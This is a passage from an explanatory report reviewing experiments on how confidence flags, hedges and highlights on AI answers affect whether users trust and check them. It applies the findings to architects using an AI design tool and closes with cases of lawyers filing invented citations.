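| Answers shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
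|---|---|---|
| Group that saw no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% |

The first-person group accepted fewer wrong answers even when those answers had no hedge. "I'm not sure" may have made people warier of the whole system, as a standing notice might, while "It's not clear" may have mainly affected the answer it was attached to. This explanation is tentative because the estimates are imprecise and the researchers did not test that comparison.

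Both wordings also caused some under-reliance. Participants accepted 3.0 percentage points fewer right answers when these had a first-person hedge, and 11.7 points fewer when they had an impersonal one. This matters in a tool that is usually right. In the earlier 1,000-answer example, the flag appears on 60 of the 100 wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones. If architects reacted as these participants did, they would accept about 5 fewer wrong answers and 3 fewer right ones with first-person flags, and about 9 fewer wrong answers and 11 fewer right ones with impersonal flags. The practice might still prefer impersonal flags if accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one. These figures are rough, because a yes-or-no medical question has little in common with a question about a façade, and the search engine in the study was wrong half the time.

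First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. On a five-point scale, their intention to rely on it averaged 2.91, compared with 3.25 for the group with no hedges and 3.36 for the impersonal group. A company selling such a tool would have a reason to avoid first-person wording, even if it reduced mistakes.

### Labels and percentages

Warren and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot correctly or incorrectly answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw no indicator, and others saw only source icons. The rest saw high or low confidence shown as a label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence with source icons. High and low confidence appeared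 on both right and wrong answers.

Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. The average was 3.77 with high confidence and 3.62 with low confidence, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. Confidence and correctness did not interact significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that a low-confidence mark reduced belief in wrong answers more than in right ones.

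The choice of display mattered even less, and no display differed significantly from any other on perceived accuracy after correction for multiple comparisons. People trusted labels slightly more than percentages (a difference of 0.13 standard deviations), although most interviewees had preferred percentages. People may have trusted percentages less because "30%" sounds worse than "low confidence", but the comparison combined people who saw high and low marks, so it can't confirm this or rule it out.

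The next screen showed whether the chatbot had been right. After that, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust or overall impressions, while the difference in trust between right and wrong answers grew from 0.08 to 1.94 standard deviations. People who already know an answer is wrong have little reason to consult an estimate of whether it is. Architects are seldom corrected so quickly, and may learn of an error only when an official rejects the drawings.

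After the reveal, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 points among those who had seen low confidence. The drop was especially large when a high-confidence answer was wrong. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable. But a more cautious threshold also produces more false flags, and this experiment could not measure what happens when someone sees dozens of them.

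The researchers also found no significant interaction between confidence level and topic, so their analysis gives little support to their suggestion that confidence indicators had less influence on medical answers. It did find that people rated medical answers as less accurate overall. A weaker influence on medical answers would be worrying because 79% of people in the researchers' separate survey considered it important to know about low confidence in health advice.

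All these results come from a fixed example. Participants couldn't ask another question or open a source, and nothing depended on their judgment. A working architect would have more reason to pay attention to a flag, but also more distractions.

### Highlighted, removed and vague text

A tool can highlight the doubtful part of an answer, remove it, or rewrite it. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, compared these approaches in a study of 148 IBM employees. Each participant read four AI-written biographies of little-known people and judged whether one statement about each person was right, with a link to Wikipedia available. On average, 43% of the facts in the original biographies were wrong.

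| Version of the biography | Correct judgments | Belief that the system is trustworthy (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 78% | 3.22 |
| Doubtful parts highlighted in orange | 66% | 3.23 |
| Reliable parts highlighted in blue | 78% | 3.31 |
| Doubtful parts removed | 86% | 3.87 |
| Doubtful parts made vague | 90% | 3.87 |

People made significantly more correct judgments when text was removed or made vague than when it was highlighted in orange. The difference between orange highlighting and the original text could be due to chance.

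The low score for orange highlighting is surprising because human annotators had identified the errors, so someone who rejected every highlighted statement and accepted every other one should have been right almost every time. Some participants may have read the orange as emphasis, or failed to connect a highlighted phrase with the statement they had to judge. Participants who saw the highlighting also opened the Wikipedia link less often than those who saw the original text (37% against 58%), though this difference was not significant either.

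Removal's success depended just as heavily on the human labels. A real tool has only its confidence score, so it would delete some correct passages and keep some wrong ones, and the architect couldn't see what a deleted passage had recommended. Vague text has a different drawback in building design. The phrase "a board with suitable fire performance" may be true, but an architect can't work out from it which board to specify. Do and Geyer also corrected the vague versions by hand before anyone saw them.

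Highlights can lead readers to believe an answer as well as to doubt it. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), models highlighted the facts from the question that they used in their answers. The highlights helped people with limited time recognise right answers, but also tended to make wrong answers look right. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, marking single words as uncertain made people agree with the AI more but did not help them detect its errors.

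The display that people like best is not necessarily the one that helps them most. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), participants preferred a version that coloured every phrase according to its score. Those who had at first rated an error-filled answer as accurate trusted the model less after seeing scores that marked the errors. The researchers had written both the answer and the scores by hand, so the colours marked the errors correctly.

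### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A flag lowers belief in right and wrong answers alike when readers have no other way to judge them. Someone who doesn't know the dose of a blood-pressure drug can only treat "low confidence" as a reason to believe any dose a little less. Suppose a flag lowers belief by the same amount, d, wherever it appears. It then widens the difference in average belief between right and wrong answers by

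d × (recall − false-flag rate).

For the flag in the 1,000-answer example, the figure in brackets is 0.5. If that flag lowered belief by 0.15 points, as low confidence did compared with high confidence in the experiment by Warren and colleagues, it would widen the difference by only 0.075 points on a five-point scale. A more accurate score would increase the figure in brackets, and a clearer or more forceful display might increase d. But a more forceful display also makes readers doubt the 90 right answers that carry a flag.

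In the experiments by Kim and colleagues and Warren and colleagues, the flags were not usefully related to errors, so the figure in brackets was about zero. The experiments therefore can't show how much an accurate flag would help, but they can show whether doubt makes readers examine an answer more closely. If it did, the flag would lower belief in wrong answers more than in right ones. Kim and colleagues found hints of this, with first-person hedges reducing acceptance of wrong answers by 8.4 points and of right ones by 3.0. Their participants could look things up. Warren and colleagues' participants had only a screenshot and showed no such difference.

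Lower agreement alone therefore does not show that a flag works. If readers of the 1,000 answers accept 50 fewer because of flags, they may have avoided 50 wrong answers or lost 50 right ones. A practice would have to count the two separately, using a real confidence score and answers already marked right or wrong.

It would also need to assign its staff at random to three groups that see the same answers. One group would see no flags, one would see flags placed by the score, and one would see the same number of flags placed at random. If the score-based flags reduced acceptance of wrong answers more than the random ones did, without causing more rejections of right answers, they would be helping readers tell right answers from wrong ones. If both kinds had the same effect, the flags would only be making readers more cautious in general, and a standing notice might do that just as well.

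## Whether users check flagged answers

An architect who sees a low-confidence flag beside a recommended insulation board may check the answer by opening the cited guide or asking a colleague. The architect may also pick a different board without checking, or use the recommended one with some unease. Checking does not guarantee that the architect will specify the right board.

Studies often merge three separate outcomes: whether users doubt an answer, whether they check it, and whether they end up with the right one. Researchers measure doubt by users' confidence ratings or by how often they agree with the tool's answer, checking by recorded clicks and searches, and success by the accuracy of the final answer. A drop in agreement may mean that users looked something up, or only that they guessed differently.

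Most of the experiments below may overstate how much doubt alone would help at work, because they used questions with only two possible answers. Anyone who rejected a wrong answer automatically gave the right one, whereas an architect who rejects the wrong insulation board still has dozens of others to choose from.

### What people report and what logs record

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. They found that 94.7% reported checking answers some of the time, 3.9% reported never checking, and 1.4% reported always checking. The survey asked how often people took each of seven steps, such as looking for more information online or talking to a friend. The 94.7% could therefore include both people who look up one answer in fifty and people who look up most answers.

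The most common steps for checking an answer were searching online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and reading what other people had written about the topic. Asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots were among the least common. This suggests that few people think of a model's confidence when they want to check something, but it doesn't show that they would ignore a flag, since a flag appears without anyone asking for it.

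Respondents' average scores were near the middle of a five-point scale, at 3.41 for "I often double-check AI responses for accuracy" and 3.10 for assuming that responses are accurate unless proven otherwise. Their reasons for checking included wanting to be accurate before sharing information (52.2%) and the importance of the subject (38.9%). In interviews before the survey, one person said that a confidence indicator would help decide "how much research I should put in myself".

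Behaviour logs show much less checking per answer. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) describes a user study of several AI chat systems that cite references. Participants hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction remained high even with systems whose references were less accurate.

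In the main experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, researchers gave 308 people eight difficult two-choice questions, with answers from a fictional AI model that was right half the time. Four of the answers had links to sources, which were the only way to check them because participants could not search the web. Participants opened at least one link in 318 of the 1,232 cases where links were available, or 26%. Checking was uneven, as 189 people never opened a link and 45 opened at least one for all four answers.

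The survey and the logs are compatible because the survey counts people and the logs count answers. If everyone checked one answer in four, 100% of people would check some of the time. A flag might have had the most influence on the 74 people, about a quarter of the total, who already opened sources for some answers but not others. The 45 people who always opened a source would have done so without a flag, and the 189 who never did might have ignored one.

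*The Decision to Verify* (2026) also found that whether someone checks a chatbot's answer depends mainly on the user. People who trusted the chatbot more were less likely to consult other sources, especially non-AI sources. An architecture practice that introduces a flag may therefore see large differences in how often colleagues using the same tool check its answers.

### An experiment that logged links and searches

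Villavicencio and colleagues ran the most detailed test of how displays of uncertainty affect checking. They recruited 275 people and excluded 83 who failed screening or attention checks. That left 192 American adults in four randomly assigned groups of 48. Nearly all had a degree, and none had a medical job. Everyone answered the same eight yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether fever is a common symptom of jock itch, a fungal skin infection. They all saw the same AI answers, four right and four wrong, with links to sources and a Google search panel on the same screen.

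One group saw no uncertainty scores. Each of the other groups saw either a single percentage for the whole answer, a diagram with a percentage for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words. Users who saw the shading could set how uncertain a word had to be to get shaded.

| Display | Agreement with the AI | Link-clicking | Web searching | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | Accuracy |
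|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| One percentage | 65.7% | No significant change | No significant change | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Scores on reasoning steps | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | No significant change | No significant change | 4.16 | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. The single percentage made people less confident in their own answers but did not make them check more. Scores on reasoning steps lowered that confidence further, and people in this group clicked and searched less than those who saw no scores. Shaded words made people agree with the AI more often but did not significantly change their checking or their confidence in their own answers. Confidence in the AI's answers did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

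Scores on reasoning steps might seem to have made people more careful if a practice measured only confidence, or careless if it measured only clicks. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a check in itself, so they saw less need for an outside source. In support of this, people who saw the diagram reported relying on the AI for 74.3% of their answers, compared with 67.5% among those who saw no scores. Twelve of the 48 people who saw the diagram did no checking, compared with five of those who saw a single percentage and four of those who saw shaded words.

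People may also have spent time on the diagram that they would otherwise have spent on sources, since the groups did not differ significantly in how long they took. Tektome's decision tree for British building regulations has a similar layout, but it also highlights the clause behind the answer, and reading that clause is a step towards checking the answer.

The true link-clicking rate with scores on reasoning steps could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 42%. The researchers compared three displays with the no-score version on about ten measures, so one or two of the significant differences could be due to chance. People probably checked more often than they would in ordinary use, because the search panel was always on the screen and the questions were about health. Even people who saw no scores often said they checked because they knew AI makes mistakes.

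### Fewer checks on right or on wrong answers

Less checking is harmful only if people skip checks that would have found errors, since skipping checks on right answers just saves time. Villavicencio and colleagues reported some results separately for right and wrong answers, but several figures in the paper's text differ from those in its table. The next two paragraphs use the figures from the text.

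People who saw scores on reasoning steps searched the web for 33.9% of the wrong answers and 15.7% of the right ones. Without scores, people searched for 34.2% of answers overall, and the rate did not vary significantly with whether the AI was right. The scores therefore probably reduced searching mostly on right answers, which is a better result than the overall drop in searching suggests and is consistent with the unchanged accuracy.

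The link-clicking figures are harder to interpret because they are inconsistent. The same people clicked links for 20.4% of wrong answers and 11.8% of right ones, which average 16%, but the group's overall rate was 31.8%. The paper's table gives higher rates for both wrong and right answers. However, it may count clicks instead of answers with at least one click, because the confidence interval for another of its link-clicking figures extends above 100%. By either set of figures, people who saw scores on reasoning steps clicked less on wrong answers than people with no scores did overall, so they probably skipped some useful checks.

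### Whether low-scored answers got more checks

To know whether a flag works, an architecture practice needs to compare how often users check flagged and unflagged answers within the same display. Suppose a tool flags half of its answers. One architect opens the source for 60% of the flagged answers and none of the others, while another opens it for 30% of each group. Both check 30% of answers overall, but only the first is using the flag. Comparing the average rates for two displays cannot show this difference.

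Villavicencio and colleagues did not report whether people checked more when the uncertainty score was higher. They analysed only whether the AI was right, which is a rough substitute for the score because wrong answers tended to have higher uncertainty. In screenshots of the single-percentage display, the four wrong answers have uncertainty scores of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, and three of the right answers have 52%, 21% and 7%. Each wrong answer scored higher than all three of these right answers, except the one at 42%, which scored below the right answer at 52%.

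These percentages could have helped people decide what to check. According to the paper's text, people who saw them reported using a web search for 51.2% of wrong answers and 39.7% of right ones. But the table shows that they reported using the AI's links less for wrong answers (50.7%) than for right ones (64.6%). People were reporting what they had based their final answer on, so they might not have counted a link they opened and found useless. Wrong answers may also have looked suspicious for other reasons, such as a weak explanation or a broken link.

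People could also have used the scores to improve their accuracy without checking any answers. Someone who rejected every answer with an uncertainty above 40% would have been right on six of the seven questions with scores listed above. But people who saw the percentages were right only 61.7% of the time and accepted 55.1% of the wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that overconfident scores may explain why the displays did not improve accuracy. Overconfidence cannot fully explain the result for the single percentage, because the wrong answers had an average uncertainty of 65%.

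More likely, people did not know how to use the number. Some complained that they could not tell how the software had determined it. A person who accepted only answers with less than 50% uncertainty would have accepted the wrong answer at 42% and rejected the right one at 52%. One participant reported having to "really dig" when the uncertainty was around 50%, and another wanted to double-check answers with many red words. These comments show that at least some people responded to the size of the score, but not how often.

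*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025) describes a very small pilot in which six people answered trivia questions with help from a version of ChatGPT. Some of ChatGPT's answers began with "I'm not sure", and every answer had a button that opened its source. Participants opened the source for 70% of the answers with a hedge and 30% of those without one.

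The difference is encouragingly large, but six people are too few to estimate how often other users would check. All six saw both hedged and unhedged answers, and there was no comparison group that saw only unhedged ones. The hedges may have raised checking from 30% to 70%, or these people may normally have checked half of all answers, with the hedges shifting their checks from unhedged answers to hedged ones.

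Sohn and colleagues measured checking and acceptance in the pilot but did not report how often people ended up right. Half of the sources were clearly unrelated to the answer. After opening a source, people accepted 58% of the answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one, so they evidently read what they opened. But the other published figures imply that people who did not open the source accepted about 62% of answers with matching sources and 99% of those with unrelated ones, even though they had no obvious way to tell these answers apart. The difference may be due to chance or to how the researchers calculated their averages, and it is another reason not to rely on the exact rates.

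### Checks that do not find the error

Opening a source often fails to correct a mistake. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, when the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. People who opened a source also spent about twice as long on the question, 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08.

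Even the gap between 37.0% and 24.2% may overstate the benefit of opening a source. People chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful or better at the questions. The effect of providing links is clearer, because the experiment assigned them at random. For wrong answers without an explanation, adding links reduced agreement from 78.2% to 68.2%. It also raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. People were therefore both more accurate and more confident, which is another reason not to use lower confidence as a measure of success.

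When an explanation contradicted itself, people were less likely to agree with a wrong answer, but they did not open sources significantly more often. Three of the 12 explanations that the researchers prepared for wrong answers were contradictory. One answered "yes" to whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave figures that put the share at about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those that had consistent ones. They seem to have noticed the contradiction and switched to the other answer.

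Like a flag, a contradiction gives the reader a reason to doubt a particular answer, but it also shows what is wrong. People still accepted about seven in ten answers with contradictions. The contradictions arose by accident on three questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the result.

Checking achieves less when the material is difficult. People in the medical experiment could search the whole web, but their accuracy stayed between about 62% and 66% with every display. One participant reported checking carefully and being very confident, but got only half of the questions right. Villavicencio and colleagues conclude that prompting people to think critically is not enough when the material is hard to understand. An architect should understand a building code better than a layperson understands material about drug approvals, but that expertise helps little if the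 architect opens only the cited page and it comes from a superseded edition.

In *The Decision to Verify*, people who knew more about chatbots did not check answers more often, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers suggest that this knowledge affects how people judge what they find when they check. Training a practice's staff to use an AI tool might therefore prevent more errors even if the practice's logs showed no increase in checking.

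An older experiment had a more favourable result. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked people to choose between pairs of sport utility vehicles by their ratio of cargo space to length. Some of the 90 people in the first experiment used a search tool built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and the others used an ordinary search engine. The last pair included a Toyota 4Runner, for which the AI tool tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down. People who used the tool relied too much on this wrong figure.

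In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues showed some users colour-coded highlights that marked information as potentially wrong. These users spotted errors substantially more often and made more accurate decisions. The task may have suited highlights unusually well, because a doubtful cargo volume is a single number and the user knows exactly what to search for. A building designer could check the minimum width of a corridor in the same way, but not the best insulation for a commercial building. The experiments are also better evidence of how people respond to well-placed highlights than of how well current models would place them.

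### Checking rates and the 1,000 answers

The 1,000-answer example shows how flags can reduce or increase the number of errors that get through, depending on what people check. In that example, 60 of the 100 wrong answers are among the 150 flagged ones, and the other 40 are among the 850 unflagged ones. Suppose for now that every check of a wrong answer finds the error. If architects check a share f of the flagged answers and a share u of the unflagged ones, then

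errors left = 100 − (60 × f + 40 × u).

The checking rates in the table are invented. In the first row, the tool has no flags and architects check a fifth of all answers at random.

| Office | Flagged answers checked | Unflagged answers checked | Total checks | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | – | 20% of all answers | 200 | 20 | 80 |
| Flags prompt more checks, other checks continue | 50% | 20% | 245 | 38 | 62 |
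| Flags prompt more checks, other checks fall | 50% | 5% | about 118 | 32 | 68 |
| Flags prompt no more checks, other checks fall | 20% | 5% | about 73 | 14 | 86 |

In the last office, architects miss more errors with flags than without them, even though the score behind the flags is the same. They check flagged answers no more often than they checked answers before, and they take the absence of a flag as a sign that an answer is safe. They find an error in about one check in five, compared with one in ten without flags, but they make too few checks to catch as many errors as before.

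If the share of unflagged answers that architects check falls to 5%, they have to check more than 30% of flagged answers to do better than they did without flags. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports a 26% click rate, which would be too low, but the answers in that study had no flags to prompt a click.

Fewer checks also save time. At ten minutes each, 200 checks take about 33 hours and 73 take about 12. The last office saves 21 hours but lets through six more errors than the office with no flags, so it loses time overall only if each missed error wastes more than about three and a half hours. The time saved might justify the extra errors if they concern colour choices in an early sketch, but not if they concern a fire door.

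Without a comparison in which answers carry no flags, the rates from the six-person pilot can't show how many errors the flag prevents. If architects checked 70% of flagged answers and 30% of unflagged ones, they would leave 46 errors. If they would have checked 30% of all answers without flags, they would have left 70 errors, and the flag would have prevented 24. But if they would have checked half of all answers without flags, they would have left 50 errors, and the flag would have prevented only four.

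Every difference in the table shrinks if some checks miss the error. If half of the checks on wrong answers find the error, the office with no flags is left with 90 errors, and the two offices in the bottom rows are left with 84 and 93. Flagged errors may also be harder or easier to find than unflagged ones, in which case the practice would need a separate success rate for each.

A practice could measure f and u for its own tool by having the software record whether each answer had a flag and whether anyone opened its link. It could then compare these records with the same records for staff who work without flags. The log would not show when someone asked a colleague, and it would count a PDF that someone opened but did not read, so the practice would also have to check whether the architects' final decisions were right.

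## How professionals respond to repeated warnings

Most participants in the experiments on flags and checking were members of the public answering a few questions outside their own field, with little at stake. An architect knows the subject, may be held responsible for a mistake, and could see flags from the same tool every working day. No published study appears to have tested how architects, engineers or plan reviewers (the officials who check drawings against the code) respond to flagged AI answers, so the evidence has to come from other professions.

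The closest research in engineering is about students. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) categorizes students' accounts of how they check AI answers. The categories include solving the problem again by hand, asking another AI model, and not checking at all.

### Acting on a flag and relaxing without one

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, often use *compliance* to mean acting on a warning, such as checking a flagged answer, and *reliance* to mean relaxing when there is no warning, such as not checking an unflagged one. False flags weaken compliance, because people who keep finding nothing wrong respond less to later flags, a problem known as *alert fatigue*. Missed errors do harm through reliance, when a wrong answer has no flag and readers therefore don't check the source.

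Both problems overlap with *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies in aviation and task monitoring found that people overlooked problems a system had failed to flag and also acted on its wrong advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed such research in 2010 and attributed the bias to how people divide their attention. If they are right, a flag mostly moves attention from one answer to another. Some lay participants in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues similarly described shaded words as an "attention guide".

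Architects could learn from their own experience with a tool to ignore flags and to trust unflagged answers. In the 1,000-answer example, 40% of flagged answers are wrong, so an architect who checks ten of them has less than a 1% chance of finding all ten right. With the more accurate tool described earlier, which gets 20 answers in 1,000 wrong, 11% of flagged answers are wrong and the chance rises to about 31%. If the architect also spot-checks 20 unflagged answers, the chance of finding no errors among those 20 is about 38% with the original tool and 84% with the better one. Users can therefore pick up both habits more easily from a more accurate tool. The habits may be sensible for most questions, since errors are rarer, but they leave the office badly prepared for a rare error about fire safety.

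Hospital prescribing software is the classic setting for alert fatigue. It might warn a doctor that two drugs interact, and the doctor can override the alert. A high override rate doesn't show whether the doctors were wrong, even if it looks like evidence of fatigue. Suppose architects dismiss 60% of the 150 flags in the 1,000-answer example. They may have dismissed exactly the 90 flags on correct answers, which would be a perfect result, or all 60 flags on wrong answers and 30 of the others. Someone has to review the individual dismissals to find out which happened.

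### Programmers and highlighted code

The experiment with professionals that comes closest to testing low-confidence flags involved programmers. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, asked 30 programmers at a large American technology company to correct flawed solutions to three short Python tasks, with up to ten minutes for each. Codex, an early OpenAI model, had written the solutions. Half of the programmers had used Python for more than five years.

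Each programmer did one task without highlights and one with highlights on tokens that Codex had given a low probability. In the remaining task, the highlights marked tokens that a programmer was likely to change. To choose these tokens, the researchers had nine other programmers correct the same solutions, with six working on each task, and highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. Both kinds of highlight covered about the same amount of text.

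| Measure | No highlights | Low-probability code highlighted | Likely changes highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| The same tokens left unchanged by people who saw no highlights | – | 76.8% | 53.5% |
| Usefulness of the highlights (out of 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

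Programmers were significantly faster with highlights on likely changes than with highlights on low-probability code. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The rows on unchanged tokens show that highlighting likely changes made programmers alter 18 percentage points more of those tokens than without highlights, while highlighting low-probability tokens made a difference of only 3 points. This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that the programmers responded to highlights only when they could see something worth changing. Many of the low-probability highlights were on correct code, such as the keyword that begins a function.

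Alert fatigue set in within ten minutes for one programmer, who recalled a low-probability highlight on every two or three lines and said "it was noise, so I completely ignored it". Programmers rated even the better highlights only neutral for usefulness, partly because the highlights marked a place without explaining what was wrong with it. One programmer didn't know whether to delete the highlighted code, add to it or suspect the whole line.

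An architecture practice would find the better highlights hard to copy, because they depended on several people having already corrected the same answer. Highlights based on token probabilities, which a tool might actually have, made almost no difference. The experiment also can't show the effects of months of use, since each programmer saw each kind of highlight for ten minutes at most. The time limit cut off 70% of attempts with no highlights or with highlights on low-probability tokens, and 44% of those with highlights on likely changes.

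### Whether unflagged answers gain credibility

Flags could make an architect believe unflagged answers more than if the tool had no flags. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found this pattern with news headlines. In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no tags. The other saw six of the 12 false headlines tagged as disputed by fact-checkers.

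On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines averaged 0.220 in the group without tags. In the other group, tagged false headlines averaged 0.187 and untagged ones 0.229. True headlines averaged 0.530 in the group without tags and 0.542 in the other. These effects are small, but the gain for untagged headlines was about a third as large as the loss for tagged ones. Of the participants asked about the untagged headlines, 21.5% thought fact-checkers had verified them.

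A second experiment, with 1,568 social media users, found a larger effect. The researchers stamped "FALSE" in red on 12 of 16 false headlines and asked participants whether they would consider sharing each story. Without any stamps, participants said they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. With stamps, the figure was 16.1% for stamped false headlines and 36.2% for unstamped ones, even though the researchers had explained that an unstamped headline might not have been checked. When they also stamped "TRUE" on most of the true headlines, the increase for unstamped headlines became a slight decrease.

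Readers seem to interpret a label by comparing it with what surrounds it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which identical Airbnb profiles carried labels attributing them to a person or to AI. The AI label lowered trust only among readers who believed they were seeing a mix of both.

If flags changed architects' acceptance of wrong answers as much as the stamps changed sharing, acceptance would fall by 13.7 points for wrong answers with a flag and rise by 6.4 points for those without one. With a recall of r, the flags would reduce the total number of wrong answers accepted only if

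13.7 × r > 6.4 × (1 − r),

which requires a recall above 32%. The flag in the 1,000-answer example, with a recall of 60%, would pass easily. A flag based on GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence would have caught only 15% of the errors in Sánchez's finance test with the whole folder, so it might have increased the number of errors accepted. The actual break-even point is probably lower, because readers should infer less from a missing flag when the tool flags few errors. Sharing a headline is also a very loose stand-in for specifying a fire door.

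An architect has more reason to trust an unflagged answer than a news reader has to trust a headline without a warning, because a tool can score every answer, while fact-checkers never examine most headlines. In the 1,000-answer example, an unflagged answer has a 4.7% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for answers overall. It is therefore reasonable to trust unflagged answers somewhat more, but dangerous to assume they are always right.

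The programming experiment allows a rough test of whether professionals overshoot in this way. With highlights on likely changes, programmers left 87.1% of the unhighlighted tokens as they were. Without any highlights, they left 79.3% of all tokens. This looks like an implied truth effect, but the 79.3% includes the faulty code that the highlights would have marked. The published averages imply that the highlights covered about 23% of the tokens, and people who saw no highlights left 53.5% of those unchanged. For the rest of the code, the figure without highlights works out at

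(79.3 − 0.23 × 53.5) / 0.77 = 87.0%.

Highlighting therefore seems to have had little or no effect on how programmers treated the unhighlighted code. This estimate is rough because the number of people who did each task varied between conditions.

One task provides slight evidence of the opposite. In a program for converting numbers to base 7, deleting one highlighted zero was enough to pass every test, but the program still failed in a case the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine programmers who saw this highlight submitted the incomplete fix, as did two of the 11 who saw no highlights. Those with the highlight submitted it sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average compared with 7.5. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that these three may have relied too much on the highlight, but leave the question open because the comparison includes only five people.

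In a medical study, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians worked with an AI system that withheld its uncertain predictions. Withholding them reduced the overall harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, in which a clinician misses a real problem. The clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. Because the system withheld uncertain predictions instead of flagging them, the study is only indirect evidence about how users treat answers with no flag.

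### Experts and wrong advice

Experts appear to follow wrong AI advice less often than lay people do, at least when the task comes from their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others, all of which had experts doing tasks that suited their jobs. Of the nine, five used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and two gave experts tasks they would not normally do. The rest had experts doing familiar work and found much weaker evidence of bias. (The survey counts three studies in this last group, for a total of ten, so it may count one twice.) Motivation may explain the pattern just as well as expertise, since online workers earn more by hurrying.

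In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the United States Military Academy followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for 1,592 members of the public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The experiment tested only one form of automation bias, following wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether the cadets would have noticed a problem the AI failed to mention.

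In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), practising pathologists similarly tended to keep their first assessment when the AI contradicted it, whether or not the AI was right. The study found automation bias at a rate of about 7%, and AI advice improved performance overall. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, although it may have made the resulting errors more severe. The study recorded few such errors, so an effect of time pressure would be hard to detect.

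Experience can also work against experts, because they often have an answer in mind before the tool gives one. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes research on pathologists estimating the percentage of tumour in a sample. When the AI gave the same wrong estimate as the pathologist, it reinforced the mistake, an effect called *false confirmation*. An architect who remembers 100 sq ft per person from an old building code, and gets the same figure from a tool, may see no reason to check the current edition. A flag on that answer might seem needlessly cautious to the architect. Time pressure weakened false confirmation in the pathology research, so giving architects more time would not necessarily solve the problem.

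### Lawyers who filed invented citations

Court filings show that some professionals fail to check AI output even when they are clearly responsible for doing so. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, a federal judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since compiled a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with some in which the use of AI is only alleged. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). A separate British count by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026 (*100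 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

Most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, so these totals don't show how many lawyers were careless. The database also gives no error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI and contained no invented material. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

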